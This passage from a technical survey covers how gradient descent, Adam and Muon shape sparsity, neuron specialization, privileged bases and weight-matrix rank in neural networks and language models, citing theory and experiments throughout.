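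According to their formula for the final weights, each training example activates exactly one neuron in the limit of small initialization. In this case, the network has both few distinct neurons and sparse activations. But the random initial weights determine which examples activate the same neuron, so those examples needn't share any meaningful property.

### One direction shared by many neurons

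In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) analyzed how training divides a direction among neurons. They trained both layers with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, on Gaussian inputs and a linear target that varies along a single direction $\theta$. Two neurons, along $\theta$ and $-\theta$, are enough to represent this target. With four or more neurons, there are also infinitely many exact solutions with neurons in other directions, like the one at 60 degrees described earlier. The gradient is zero at every exact solution, so training would stay at any of them if it started there.

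From a small enough initialization, however, every neuron turns toward $\theta$ or $-\theta$, depending on the sign of its output weight. For this kind of data, the target pulls every neuron toward one of these two directions with a strength that doesn't depend on where the neuron points. In one run with 1,000 neurons, all of them first came within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of their final directions at step 3,540, while the error fell below $10^{-6}$ only at step 6,440.

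Among the exact solutions, those along $\pm\theta$ have the smallest total size, so here training does reach nearly the smallest possible norm. But the norm doesn't determine how much each neuron contributes. That depends on the initialization. Tsikouras and colleagues define

$$G_j=\tfrac12\bigl(|a_j|+\text{the component of }w_j\text{ toward its final direction}\bigr),$$

using the initial weights, and prove that neuron $j$ ends up with a share proportional to $G_j^2$ among the neurons that turn the same way. If two neurons start with $|a|=\|w\|=\alpha$, and one already points in the final direction while the other is perpendicular to it, their values of $G$ are $\alpha$ and $\alpha/2$. The first ends up with four times the share of the second. In experiments with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width.

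The trained layer has only two distinct directions, but all its neurons remain in use. An input on the positive side of $\theta$ activates nearly all the neurons that point along $\theta$, and an input on the negative side activates nearly all the others. On average, an input activates about half of the neurons, the same fraction as in a layer with random weights.

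## Which basis the bias favours: inputs, neurons and optimizers

A vector is sparse only with respect to a choice of axes. For example, $(1,0)$ has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$, which has two. The rotation leaves the L2 norm at 1 and raises the L1 norm to 1.41. A bias toward sparse vectors therefore requires something that singles out the axes, which in a diagonal linear network is the wiring. The rank of a matrix and the number of distinct neurons don't depend on the axes, so a fully connected network can favour low rank and few distinct neurons without favouring any coordinate.

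The basis also matters inside the network. If training favoured the axes of a hidden layer, individual neurons might represent features, and researchers could interpret those neurons directly. Otherwise, features could point in any direction, and researchers would need a method such as a sparse autoencoder to find them.

### Rotating the inputs

Suppose the first layer of a network is fully connected, so neuron $j$ computes $w_j\cdot x$, and the rest of the network depends on $x$ only through these products. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_j$ on one example is $\delta_jx$, where the number $\delta_j$ also depends on $x$ only through the products.

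If we rotate every input $x$ by a matrix $U$ and rotate the initial weights $w_j$ in the same way, their products stay the same, because $Uw_j\cdot Ux=w_j\cdot x$. The gradient becomes $\delta_jUx$, which is the original gradient rotated by $U$. So after every step of gradient descent, the rotated network's weights are the original network's weights rotated by $U$, and its prediction for $Ux$ equals the original network's prediction for $x$.

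Initial weights usually come from a distribution, such as a Gaussian, that is the same in every direction. Rotating the starting weights then leaves their probability unchanged, so rotating the data doesn't affect how well the network learns on average. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) prove this in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, whatever the layers above the first look like, and call such training rotation invariant. It treats every rotated set of axes the same way, so it can't prefer the input coordinates.

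They also show how much error rotation invariance can cause, using a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. Its $d$ rows, each multiplied by a random sign, are the examples, and the label is the first input coordinate. The network trains on $k$ of them. Because the rows are perpendicular, a rotation can line them up with the coordinate axes, one example per axis, and a rotation-invariant method must do equally well on the rotated data. In the rotated data, no training example lies along the same axis as an unseen example, whose label is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The best prediction for an unseen example is therefore 0, which has a squared error of 1, so the average error over all $d$ examples is at least $1-k/d$.

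The diagonal network does far better on this kind of problem. Its error is at most about $(\log d)/k$ for inputs between 0 and 1. For a version with inputs and labels of 0 or 1, Warmuth and colleagues prove that rotation-invariant methods have an error of at least $\tfrac14\bigl(1-\tfrac{k}{d-1}\bigr)$. With $d = 1{,}024$ inputs and $k = 512$ examples, this lower bound is about 0.125, half the error of always guessing $\tfrac12$, while the upper bound for the diagonal network is about 0.014.

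Adding fully connected linear layers doesn't help, even though products of matrices have a bias toward low rank. With a single output, the product of the layers is one row, whose only singular value is its L2 norm. A special initialization doesn't help much either. For linear networks with two fully connected layers, Warmuth and colleagues prove that the average error over the $d$ possible target coordinates is at least $1-(2k+1)/d$, whatever the initial weights.

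### More data than inputs

The bound $1-k/d$ falls to zero once there are as many examples as inputs, which is the more common situation in practice. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that the disadvantage persists if the labels are noisy. Their training set contains $m$ copies of each of $d$ perpendicular examples. Each label is the first coordinate plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Any rotation-invariant method then has an expected error of at least

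$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m}.$$

With $d=1{,}000$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $m=10$, the bound is 0.091, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero. Ordinary least squares comes close to the bound, with an error of $\sigma^2/m=0.1$. A method given the relevant coordinate in advance would have an error of 0.0001. The noise pushes all 1,000 coefficients slightly away from their true values, and a rotation-invariant method cannot single out the 999 that should be zero.

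With this much data the least-squares solution is unique, so a diagonal network and the plain linear model would both reach it if trained for long enough. The diagonal network learns the large coefficient first and passes very close to the sparse target before it starts to fit the noise, so its advantage depends on stopping training at the right time. Gradient descent on the plain linear model learns the signal and the noise at the same rate.

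Classification shows the same gap even without added noise. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, study logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, more examples than inputs, and $s$ nonzero coefficients. If each example's label is the exact probability of the positive class, the true coefficients minimize the training loss, and plain gradient descent finds them. Ordinary datasets instead label each example with a single class, here drawn at random with that probability. Every rotation-invariant method then has an excess loss at least proportional to $(d-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, while the diagonal network achieves one proportional to $s\log d/n$. For 10,000 inputs and 10 nonzero coefficients, the numerators are 9,999 and 92, though the constant factors also matter.

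These bounds assume inputs without preferred directions, or use random signs to the same effect, so they don't rule out that fully connected networks benefit from simple structure. In real data, the inputs may form clusters or vary much more along some directions than others, and gradient descent can adapt to this. In Chizat and Bach's experiment with 15-dimensional inputs, for instance, training both layers helped because only two dimensions were informative. Rotation invariance implies that the benefit would have been the same if those two dimensions had been mixtures of all 15 coordinates.

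### Adam depends on the axes

Most large models are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and the rotation argument fails for Adam. For each parameter $i$, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step this is nearly $-\eta$ times the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is $(3,4)$, gradient descent moves parallel to it, while Adam moves parallel to $(1,1)$, about 8 degrees away. In rotated axes where the same gradient is $(5,0)$, Adam would move parallel to it.

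*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows that this can change what a network learns. The data form three clusters in the plane, two from one class and one from the other, and the best boundary between the classes is a bent line. Vasudeva and others had already shown that, on these data, a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary with gradient descent and a bent one, close to the best possible, with Adam. DePavia and colleagues rotated the data by 5.6 degrees. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data, but Adam's became straight and worse than gradient descent's. They proved the effect for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient, and observed it in experiments with Adam itself.

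So Adam's bias depends on the input axes, but it need not favour solutions that use few of them. Warmuth and colleagues found that, for a plain linear model, Adam's path bends away from the sparse target and Adam learns the noise before the signal. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i}$ lets coefficients with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones, which removes the useful coordinate's head start.

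### Special axes inside a transformer

In a hidden layer, the activation function treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. A ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. But rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41,0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ again. Interpretability researchers therefore call the neuron basis a privileged basis. This could make features line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

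The residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis by design. Each layer reads from it through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the stream and adjusting all these matrices to undo the rotation would leave the model's function essentially unchanged. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and contribute a little to every coordinate. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, its typical contribution to each coordinate would be about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3 percent, of its length.

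In large transformers, however, Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream can be up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured each activation vector's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is high if a few entries are far larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the entries should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were much higher but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the stream's original coordinates were special.

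Replacing LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations between layers, with a version that doesn't depend on the axes left the outliers in place. This suggests that LayerNorm's slight dependence on the axes doesn't cause them. Rounding errors also seem unlikely to be the cause, because rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and its layers, and it performed as well as the original. The kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the same activations still had large outliers when rotated into the axes that the layers use. When every layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished in those axes too. This suggested that something in training favors the axes of the weight matrices, and Adam was the strongest remaining candidate. They attributed the outliers to Adam only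 provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it.

A later replication made that comparison on a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With SGD and momentum (a running average of past gradients), it stayed near the Gaussian value throughout, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The model was small, but only the optimizer differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that Adam caused the rise.

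High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusually large, but it doesn't show that each coordinate represents a feature. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had only 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The choice of optimizer may also matter less when training starts from an existing model. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in activation kurtosis between models distilled with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimizer. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two.

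### Which solutions Adam and Muon favor

Muon treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradients and sets all the average's nonzero singular values to 1. The resulting update rotates along with the axes, as gradient descent's does and Adam's does not, but Muon and gradient descent have different biases.

The difference is easiest to see in classification, where only the direction of the weights converges. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that each optimizer tends toward a large margin for a given size of the weights, but the norm that defines size depends on the optimizer. It is the L2 norm for gradient descent, the L-infinity norm (the largest absolute value of any weight) for Adam, and the largest spectral norm (largest singular value) of any weight matrix for Muon.

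Consider a linear classifier trained on a single positive example, either the vector $(1,2)$ or a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The table gives the direction with the largest margin under each measure.

| Size of the weights | Solution for $(1,2)$ | Solution for $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ | Algorithm with this bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute entries, or of singular values | $(0,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ | none of the three on a plain linear model |
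| Root of the sum of squares | $(1,2)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ | gradient descent |
| Largest entry, or largest singular value | $(1,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ | Adam for entries, Muon for singular values |

Adam and Muon are thus biased away from sparsity and low rank here. Once one entry reaches a certain size, the others can grow to match it without increasing the norm, so the best solution uses all of them. The same reasoning applies to diagonal networks. If every parameter is at most 1 in absolute value, so is each coefficient $u_iv_i$, and the classifier with the largest margin is the L-infinity max-margin classifier. Gradient descent on the same network would favor the L1 solution.

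Gronich and Vardi's theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem, and in a diagonal network that point could still be sparse. The theorem assumes that the learning rate decays and that the direction of the weights converges, and its main results need a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU. For Adam it omits $\epsilon$, and for Muon it assumes exact singular values.

Computing exact singular values at every step would be too slow, so Muon divides the matrix by its norm plus a small constant and applies a polynomial five times, which brings the singular values close to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version loses the spectral bias in linear classification. As the loss goes to zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant. The polynomial is nearly linear for small inputs, so it multiplies all the singular values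 by nearly the same factor, and Muon turns into gradient descent with a different step size. Its classifier then approaches the one with the largest L2 margin.

This result has little bearing on ordinary training runs. With Muon's default constant of $10^{-7}$, five applications of the polynomial multiply very small singular values by about 485, so the update becomes linear only once the gradient falls below roughly $10^{-10}$. A language model's loss stays well above zero, so its gradient should never get that small. Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral bias exactly. Wu and colleagues give examples in which Muon then ends at a direction that maximizes neither margin. They recover the spectral bias by slowly increasing the number of polynomial steps during training.

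### Learning everything at once

Muon also changes the order in which a network learns. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns large singular values first, whereas Muon moves all of them at the same speed. In the earlier example with targets 2 and 1, each layer's factor grows at a constant rate under Muon, so both singular values follow $\sigma=t^2$ from a start near zero. The smaller one reaches its target at time 1 and the larger one at time 1.41, so the network doesn't pass through a nearly rank-1 stage.

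Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested how this affects generalization. In one task, a linear network had seven types of input and seven types of output, connected by a shared 64 × 64 layer. The same four items appeared in every input type, each with its own code, and the network had to produce the same output for an item regardless of the types. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output type. SGD learned a shared representation of about rank 4, which also worked for the other 35 combinations. A simplified Muon without momentum fitted the training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

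Learning one thing at a time can help or hurt, depending on which signal is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which the position of one pixel identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied mostly on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger signal, the SGD networks relied on it more than the Muon networks did.

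Adam also loses much of the low-rank bias in matrix problems. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to Adam's dependence on the basis in which the factors are written. In a factorization $W=UV^\top$, multiplying both factors by the same rotation matrix $Q$ leaves $W$ unchanged, because $(UQ)(VQ)^\top=UV^\top$. Gradient descent and Muon produce the same sequence of matrices $W$ whether they start from $(U,V)$ or $(UQ,VQ)$, but Adam doesn't.

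Singh then used nine optimizers to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. At their best learning rates, the four optimizers whose updates rotate with the factors all had average relative errors below 0.3, and the five that treat coordinates separately all had larger errors. Adam's error was between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate for which it fitted the data. Gradually replacing Adam's separate $v_i$ with a single shared value reduced the error to 0.20, so the separate scaling caused the higher error, rather than Adam's other components.

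Rotation symmetry only partly explains the results, which also depend on how fast an optimizer grows small singular values relative to large ones. One of the five, a sign-based method with momentum, lacks the symmetry but recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the learning rate decayed slowly enough. A method that has the symmetry but grows small singular values too quickly had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's.

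The same symmetry exists in attention heads, where only the product of the query and key matrices affects the output. Singh initialized transformers that computed the same function but whose query and key matrices differed by a rotation in each head. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 percent. Adam also produced higher-rank changes to the attention weights than gradient descent did. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw fairly low-rank changes in attention products even with Adam, so Adam seems to weaken the low-rank bias in transformers rather than remove it.

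Adam favors sparsity more strongly than SGD in at least one setting, training with fresh label noise, which keeps the parameters moving. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, found that SGD then drifts toward solutions that have a small sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adam drifts toward solutions that have a small sum of the square roots of those entries.

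For a diagonal network with $\beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, the diagonal entries are proportional to $u_i^2$ and $v_i^2$. If all inputs have the same scale, SGD therefore minimizes the L1 norm, $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, and Adam minimizes $\sum_i\sqrt{|\beta_i|}$. The sum of square roots penalizes splitting a coefficient much more. For the equation $\beta_1+1.1\beta_2=1.1$, the L1 norm of $(0.55,0.5)$ is only 5 percent higher than that of $(0,1)$, but the sum of square roots is 45 percent higher. In experiments, Adam recovered sparse targets from less data than SGD. It had no such advantage in deep matrix factorization, where the singular values are sparse instead of the coordinates.

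This is consistent with the finding that Adam's path bends away from sparse targets in a plain linear model. Adam's bias depends on the coordinates of the parameters, so it leads to sparsity only if the network's design makes those coordinates the right ones.

### Neurons that specialize

Whether neurons represent single features depends on the data as well as the activation function. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), using data from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. The center of each cluster lay along its own coordinate. Within each cluster, the target was a nonlinear function of one other coordinate, also unique to that cluster. The remaining ten coordinates were irrelevant. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons had to predict the target without labels showing which cluster each input came from.

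They counted a neuron as specialized if its weight vector lay within about 26 degrees of the plane spanned by one cluster's center and its relevant coordinate. They called a specialized neuron monosemantic if that cluster contributed more than half of its activation energy, which is its mean squared activation summed over clusters. They counted only active neurons, meaning the smallest group that accounts for 99.9 percent of the layer's importance to the output. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. In the gated variants, ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron applies an activation function to one linear function of the input and multiplies the result by a second linear function of the input.

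| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized | Monosemantic, among the specialized | Both, among the active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

Essentially no neurons would count as specialized if the weights were randomly oriented, so training produces the effect. But most active ReLU neurons did not match any single cluster. The gated networks had a higher share of monosemantic neurons mainly because they used far fewer neurons overall. The ReLU network had more monosemantic neurons in total, about 400 compared with about 170 in the ReGLU network.

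The clusters' directions coincided with the input axes in this experiment, which could have helped an optimizer that depends on the axes. A second experiment avoided this by using 50 clusters whose directions weren't aligned with the axes or perpendicular to each other. There, 22.2 percent of active ReLU neurons specialized, and 99.5 percent of those were monosemantic.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialization can happen under gradient flow with small initial weights, through the early alignment described above. Each neuron's direction approaches the plane of one cluster, and its random initial direction determines which cluster. With 25 clusters, about 200 neurons are enough to give a 99 percent probability that every cluster gets at least one. The proof covers only early training on a particular cubic target, and it concerns the weights' directions rather than when the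 neurons are active.

These networks come closer to dictionary-like features than the earlier examples do, since different neurons respond to different kinds of input. But each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas several features of a language model can apply to the same input. For example, a sentence can be in French, about cooking and sarcastic at the same time.

### Shared neurons by accident

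Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

At the start of training, random weights make one neuron respond slightly more strongly to a given feature than the others. Training can then increase this difference until that neuron alone represents the feature. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two features, it ends up representing both. If each of $n$ features is assigned to one of $m$ neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is $n(n-1)/2m$. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons represent none of the features.

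Random initial weights matter both in this account and in the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues, but in opposite ways. In the theorem, each neuron ends up representing one cluster, and many neurons may represent the same cluster. In this account, each feature ends up with one neuron, which may also represent other features.

Accidental sharing does not increase the loss in the simplest version of this setup, because two features never occur in the same input. If they did, the network could confuse them, and the resulting errors would push training to separate them. How common accidental sharing is in large models therefore depends on how often features occur together.

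Measurements of polysemantic neurons can be misleading. A neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks may just be responding to the word "bank" before the model distinguishes the two meanings, rather than representing two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that shared word forms account for most of the overlap that standard metrics attribute to superposition.

### Neurons in a trained language model

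Even if many neurons are polysemantic, a small number of them may be enough to explain how a model does a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such small groups, called circuits, in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was choosing the verb form, such as "is" or "are", that matches a sentence's subject. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

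Each MLP layer of a transformer computes neuron activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to write the result to the residual stream. When the team built circuits from the coordinates of that output instead of the neurons, they needed about 100 times as many components. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, while nothing in the design singles out the output coordinates. They also suggest that gated layers, such as Llama's, may make neurons sparser, which would fit the results of Abedsoltan and colleagues.

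In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, the team picked 23 with informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital's name. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, weakening the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

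A small circuit can contain neurons that aren't monosemantic, though. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated features can still belong to a small circuit for a task that involves only one of them. Researchers would have to check the same neurons across many kinds of text to find out whether each has a single meaning. Arora and colleagues also note that the circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

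## Rank and spectra measured in large trained models

The theory of matrix products predicts that training makes a few singular values grow large while the rest stay small. Researchers can compute singular values from any saved model, so they can check this prediction in networks that no theorem covers. They look at three kinds of matrix: the weights of a layer, the change in those weights over a stretch of training, and the activations of a layer on a batch of text, with one row per token (a word or part of a word). One of these matrices can have low rank while another from the same layer has high rank.

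### Measures of rank that disagree

Trained weight matrices almost never have a singular value of exactly zero, so their rank is nearly always full. Researchers therefore use continuous measures, most often the effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the singular values $\sigma_i$, normalized to sum to 1) and the stable rank (the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the largest $\sigma_i^2$).

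Suppose matrix A has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, while matrix B has 20 equal singular values. The last column of the table gives the values for a large square matrix with independent Gaussian entries, which is roughly what a weight matrix looks like before training.

| Measure | A | B | Random matrix, as a share of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 101 | 20 | 100% |
| Effective rank | 89 | 20 | 80% |
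| Effective rank with $\sigma_i^2$ in place of $\sigma_i$ | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Stable rank | 2 | 20 | 25% |
| Singular values needed for 95% of their sum | 96 | 19 | 77% |

A has a much higher effective rank than B but a much lower stable rank. The stable rank mostly depends on how large the largest singular value is relative to the others, while the effective rank also reflects the many small ones.

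Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer the effective rank because of a compression experiment. They replaced each weight matrix in a language model with a product of two thinner ones. The model kept its quality when the thinner matrices' rank equaled the effective rank of the original, and got much worse at lower ranks. The model therefore depended on the small singular values that the stable rank ignores.

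Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Some square the singular values, and others leave out the exponential, so matrix B scores $\ln 20\approx3.0$ instead of 20. Trends within a paper are therefore more informative than comparing numbers between papers.

### How the spectra of trained weights look

In the late 2010s, Martin and Mahoney found that weight matrices in large pretrained networks have heavy-tailed spectra. Their large singular values thin out gradually, roughly as a power law, whereas those of a random matrix end at a sharp upper edge. A heavy-tailed matrix has some very strong directions but no clear gap between them and the rest, so it isn't low-rank in the sense of the theorems.

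Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked singular values during training in image classifiers, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank (without the exponential) tended to fall. The linear theory predicts this by assuming that the singular vectors of adjacent layers align. Yunis and colleagues found that practical networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, although weight decay produced some alignment in certain cases. The trend may therefore have a different cause in these networks.

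The decline also stops far short of low rank. The 2026 paper *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracked the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer transformer for 30,000 steps, counting the singular values that hold 99 percent of the total energy (presumably the sum of squares). The count stayed well above one, and the smallest singular value did not fall to zero in any layer. This rules out a collapse to a few directions, though not a milder decline.

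Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, compared eleven GPT-2-style models of different sizes, trained on text in several languages. The effective rank fell in the last few layers, most clearly in the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection). The overall size of these two matrices rose almost linearly with depth. The pattern recurs across languages and tokenizers, so it probably doesn't come from a particular dataset, but all eleven models share one architecture.

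*Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* reports that in the same two kinds of matrix, the largest singular value quickly pulls away from the rest early in training. This spectrum resembles that of matrix A, with a low stable rank and possibly still a high effective rank. The paper treats it as a defect that slows training, whereas in the linear theory, gradient descent finds simple solutions because a few directions grow fast.

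The shape of the spectrum may also settle early. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models, *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found that the list of singular values soon reached a cosine similarity near 1 with the final list, while the weights were still far from their final values. Part of this contrast comes from using cosine similarity, which is usually fairly high between two sorted lists of positive numbers. The spectrum of a random square matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a completely flat spectrum, while two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity near zero.

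Initialization also affects the final spectra. Garbers and Oh trained GPT-2-style models from random weights whose spectra imitated those of trained models. Training moved the spectra toward the usual shape but didn't remove all the differences. The model that copied both the sizes and the spectra reached a validation perplexity of 22.2, compared with 21.7 for the standard initialization (lower is better). Each result comes from a single run, so the small gap may be noise, but there is no sign that a concentrated spectrum helps without the right directions.

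### The effect of the data

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking, and varied the amount of data and the weight decay separately. With 30 percent of the possible sums and no weight decay, the network memorized its examples, and its weights didn't become low-rank. With strong weight decay, the rank fell as the network began to generalize. With 90 percent of the sums, the network learned a low-rank solution from the start of training, even without weight decay.

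Networks trained to memorize random labels also ended up with higher-rank weights than networks trained on the true labels. Gradient descent's bias toward low rank can't explain this difference by itself, because the algorithm was the same in both cases. For training to reach lower-rank weights, the data must also have a simple pattern to find. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which gradient descent on a matrix factorization recovers larger singular values first only if the target's singular values differ in size.

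An intervention by Andriianov and colleagues supports the link between rank and memorization. They trained small networks on handwritten digits after replacing 60 percent of the labels with random ones. Networks trained with a penalty that lowers the rank of the weights were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on clean test data than those trained with ordinary weight decay, and they memorized fewer of the wrong labels.

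### Weight decay

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1. By itself, this shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor and leaves its effective rank unchanged. The penalty of Andriianov and colleagues instead subtracts about the same amount from each singular value, as a nuclear-norm penalty would. Subtracting 0.05 turns singular values of 1 and 0.1 into 0.95 and 0.05, whereas multiplying by 0.95 turns them into 0.95 and 0.095.

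In a LLaMA-style language model with 257 million parameters, one setting of this penalty cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with training without it, while raising the validation loss by only 1.1 percent. Weights with less than half the effective rank can therefore achieve nearly the same loss, but training without the penalty doesn't find them. Any implicit bias toward low rank in this model is far from minimizing the rank.

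The penalty worked less well when applied after pretraining. Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 124 million parameters using the penalty and reached the same effective rank, but at a much higher loss. The rank may be hard to change once training has settled, although the fine-tuning was also short.

Weight decay can lower the rank of a product of two matrices, because penalizing the factors amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of the product. Kobayashi and colleagues work out a simple linear case. If the target singular values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a penalty of strength 0.4 leaves singular values of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the product. Applied to a single matrix, the same penalty would divide all five values by 1.4 and set none to zero.

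In a language model with 125 million parameters, Kobayashi and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.1, a common default, noticeably reduced the rank of both attention products, query–key and value–projection. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of their sum. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found that matching rows of the query and key matrices have nearly equal norms, as the theory predicts after enough training with weight decay. This shows that weight decay works as a nuclear-norm penalty in that model, but not that the penalty is strong enough to make the products low-rank.

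A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained billion-parameter OLMo-2 models with different amounts of weight decay. At the default of 0.1, the query–key and value–projection products in attention both stayed close to full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query–key product fell by about half, while that of the value–projection product barely changed. In Llama-2 models, the value–projection rank stayed stable up to a weight decay of 1.0, then collapsed, and performance dropped sharply.

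The theory treats the two products alike, so it doesn't explain this difference. The model may need many directions to copy information between positions but fewer to determine which positions to attend to. The linear theory can describe how strongly weight decay favors low rank, but how far the rank falls depends on how much reducing it increases the training loss.

The design of an attention head already limits the rank of these products, so "full rank" means the highest rank the head allows. In a model with 2,048 dimensions and heads of 128 dimensions, each product is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with a rank of at most 128, about 6 percent of the maximum for a matrix that size. Here the architecture reduces the rank far more than weight decay does.

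Han and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict a text's sentiment or topic from the models' activations. The classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with stronger weight decay, which suggests that properties like these were easier to identify as directions in the activations. These models also learned new tasks better during fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that lower-rank attention might contribute to this, but their experiments don't separate its effect from the other effects of weight decay.

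### Muon and Adam

The optimizer Muon gives all the singular values of each update nearly the same size, so it should produce flatter spectra than Adam. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, confirmed this in a language model with 160 million parameters. Muon gave the attention and MLP weights higher effective ranks (computed from squared singular values) than Adam did, throughout training and across ten random seeds. Its models also had a lower loss after the same number of steps, so the comparison was not between models with equal loss.

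Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, largely removed this difference by training two 561-million-parameter models on the same data and tuning them to reach similar benchmark scores. The query, key and value matrices still had a notably higher stable rank with Muon. Models trained with different optimizers can thus perform about equally well and have quite different spectra.

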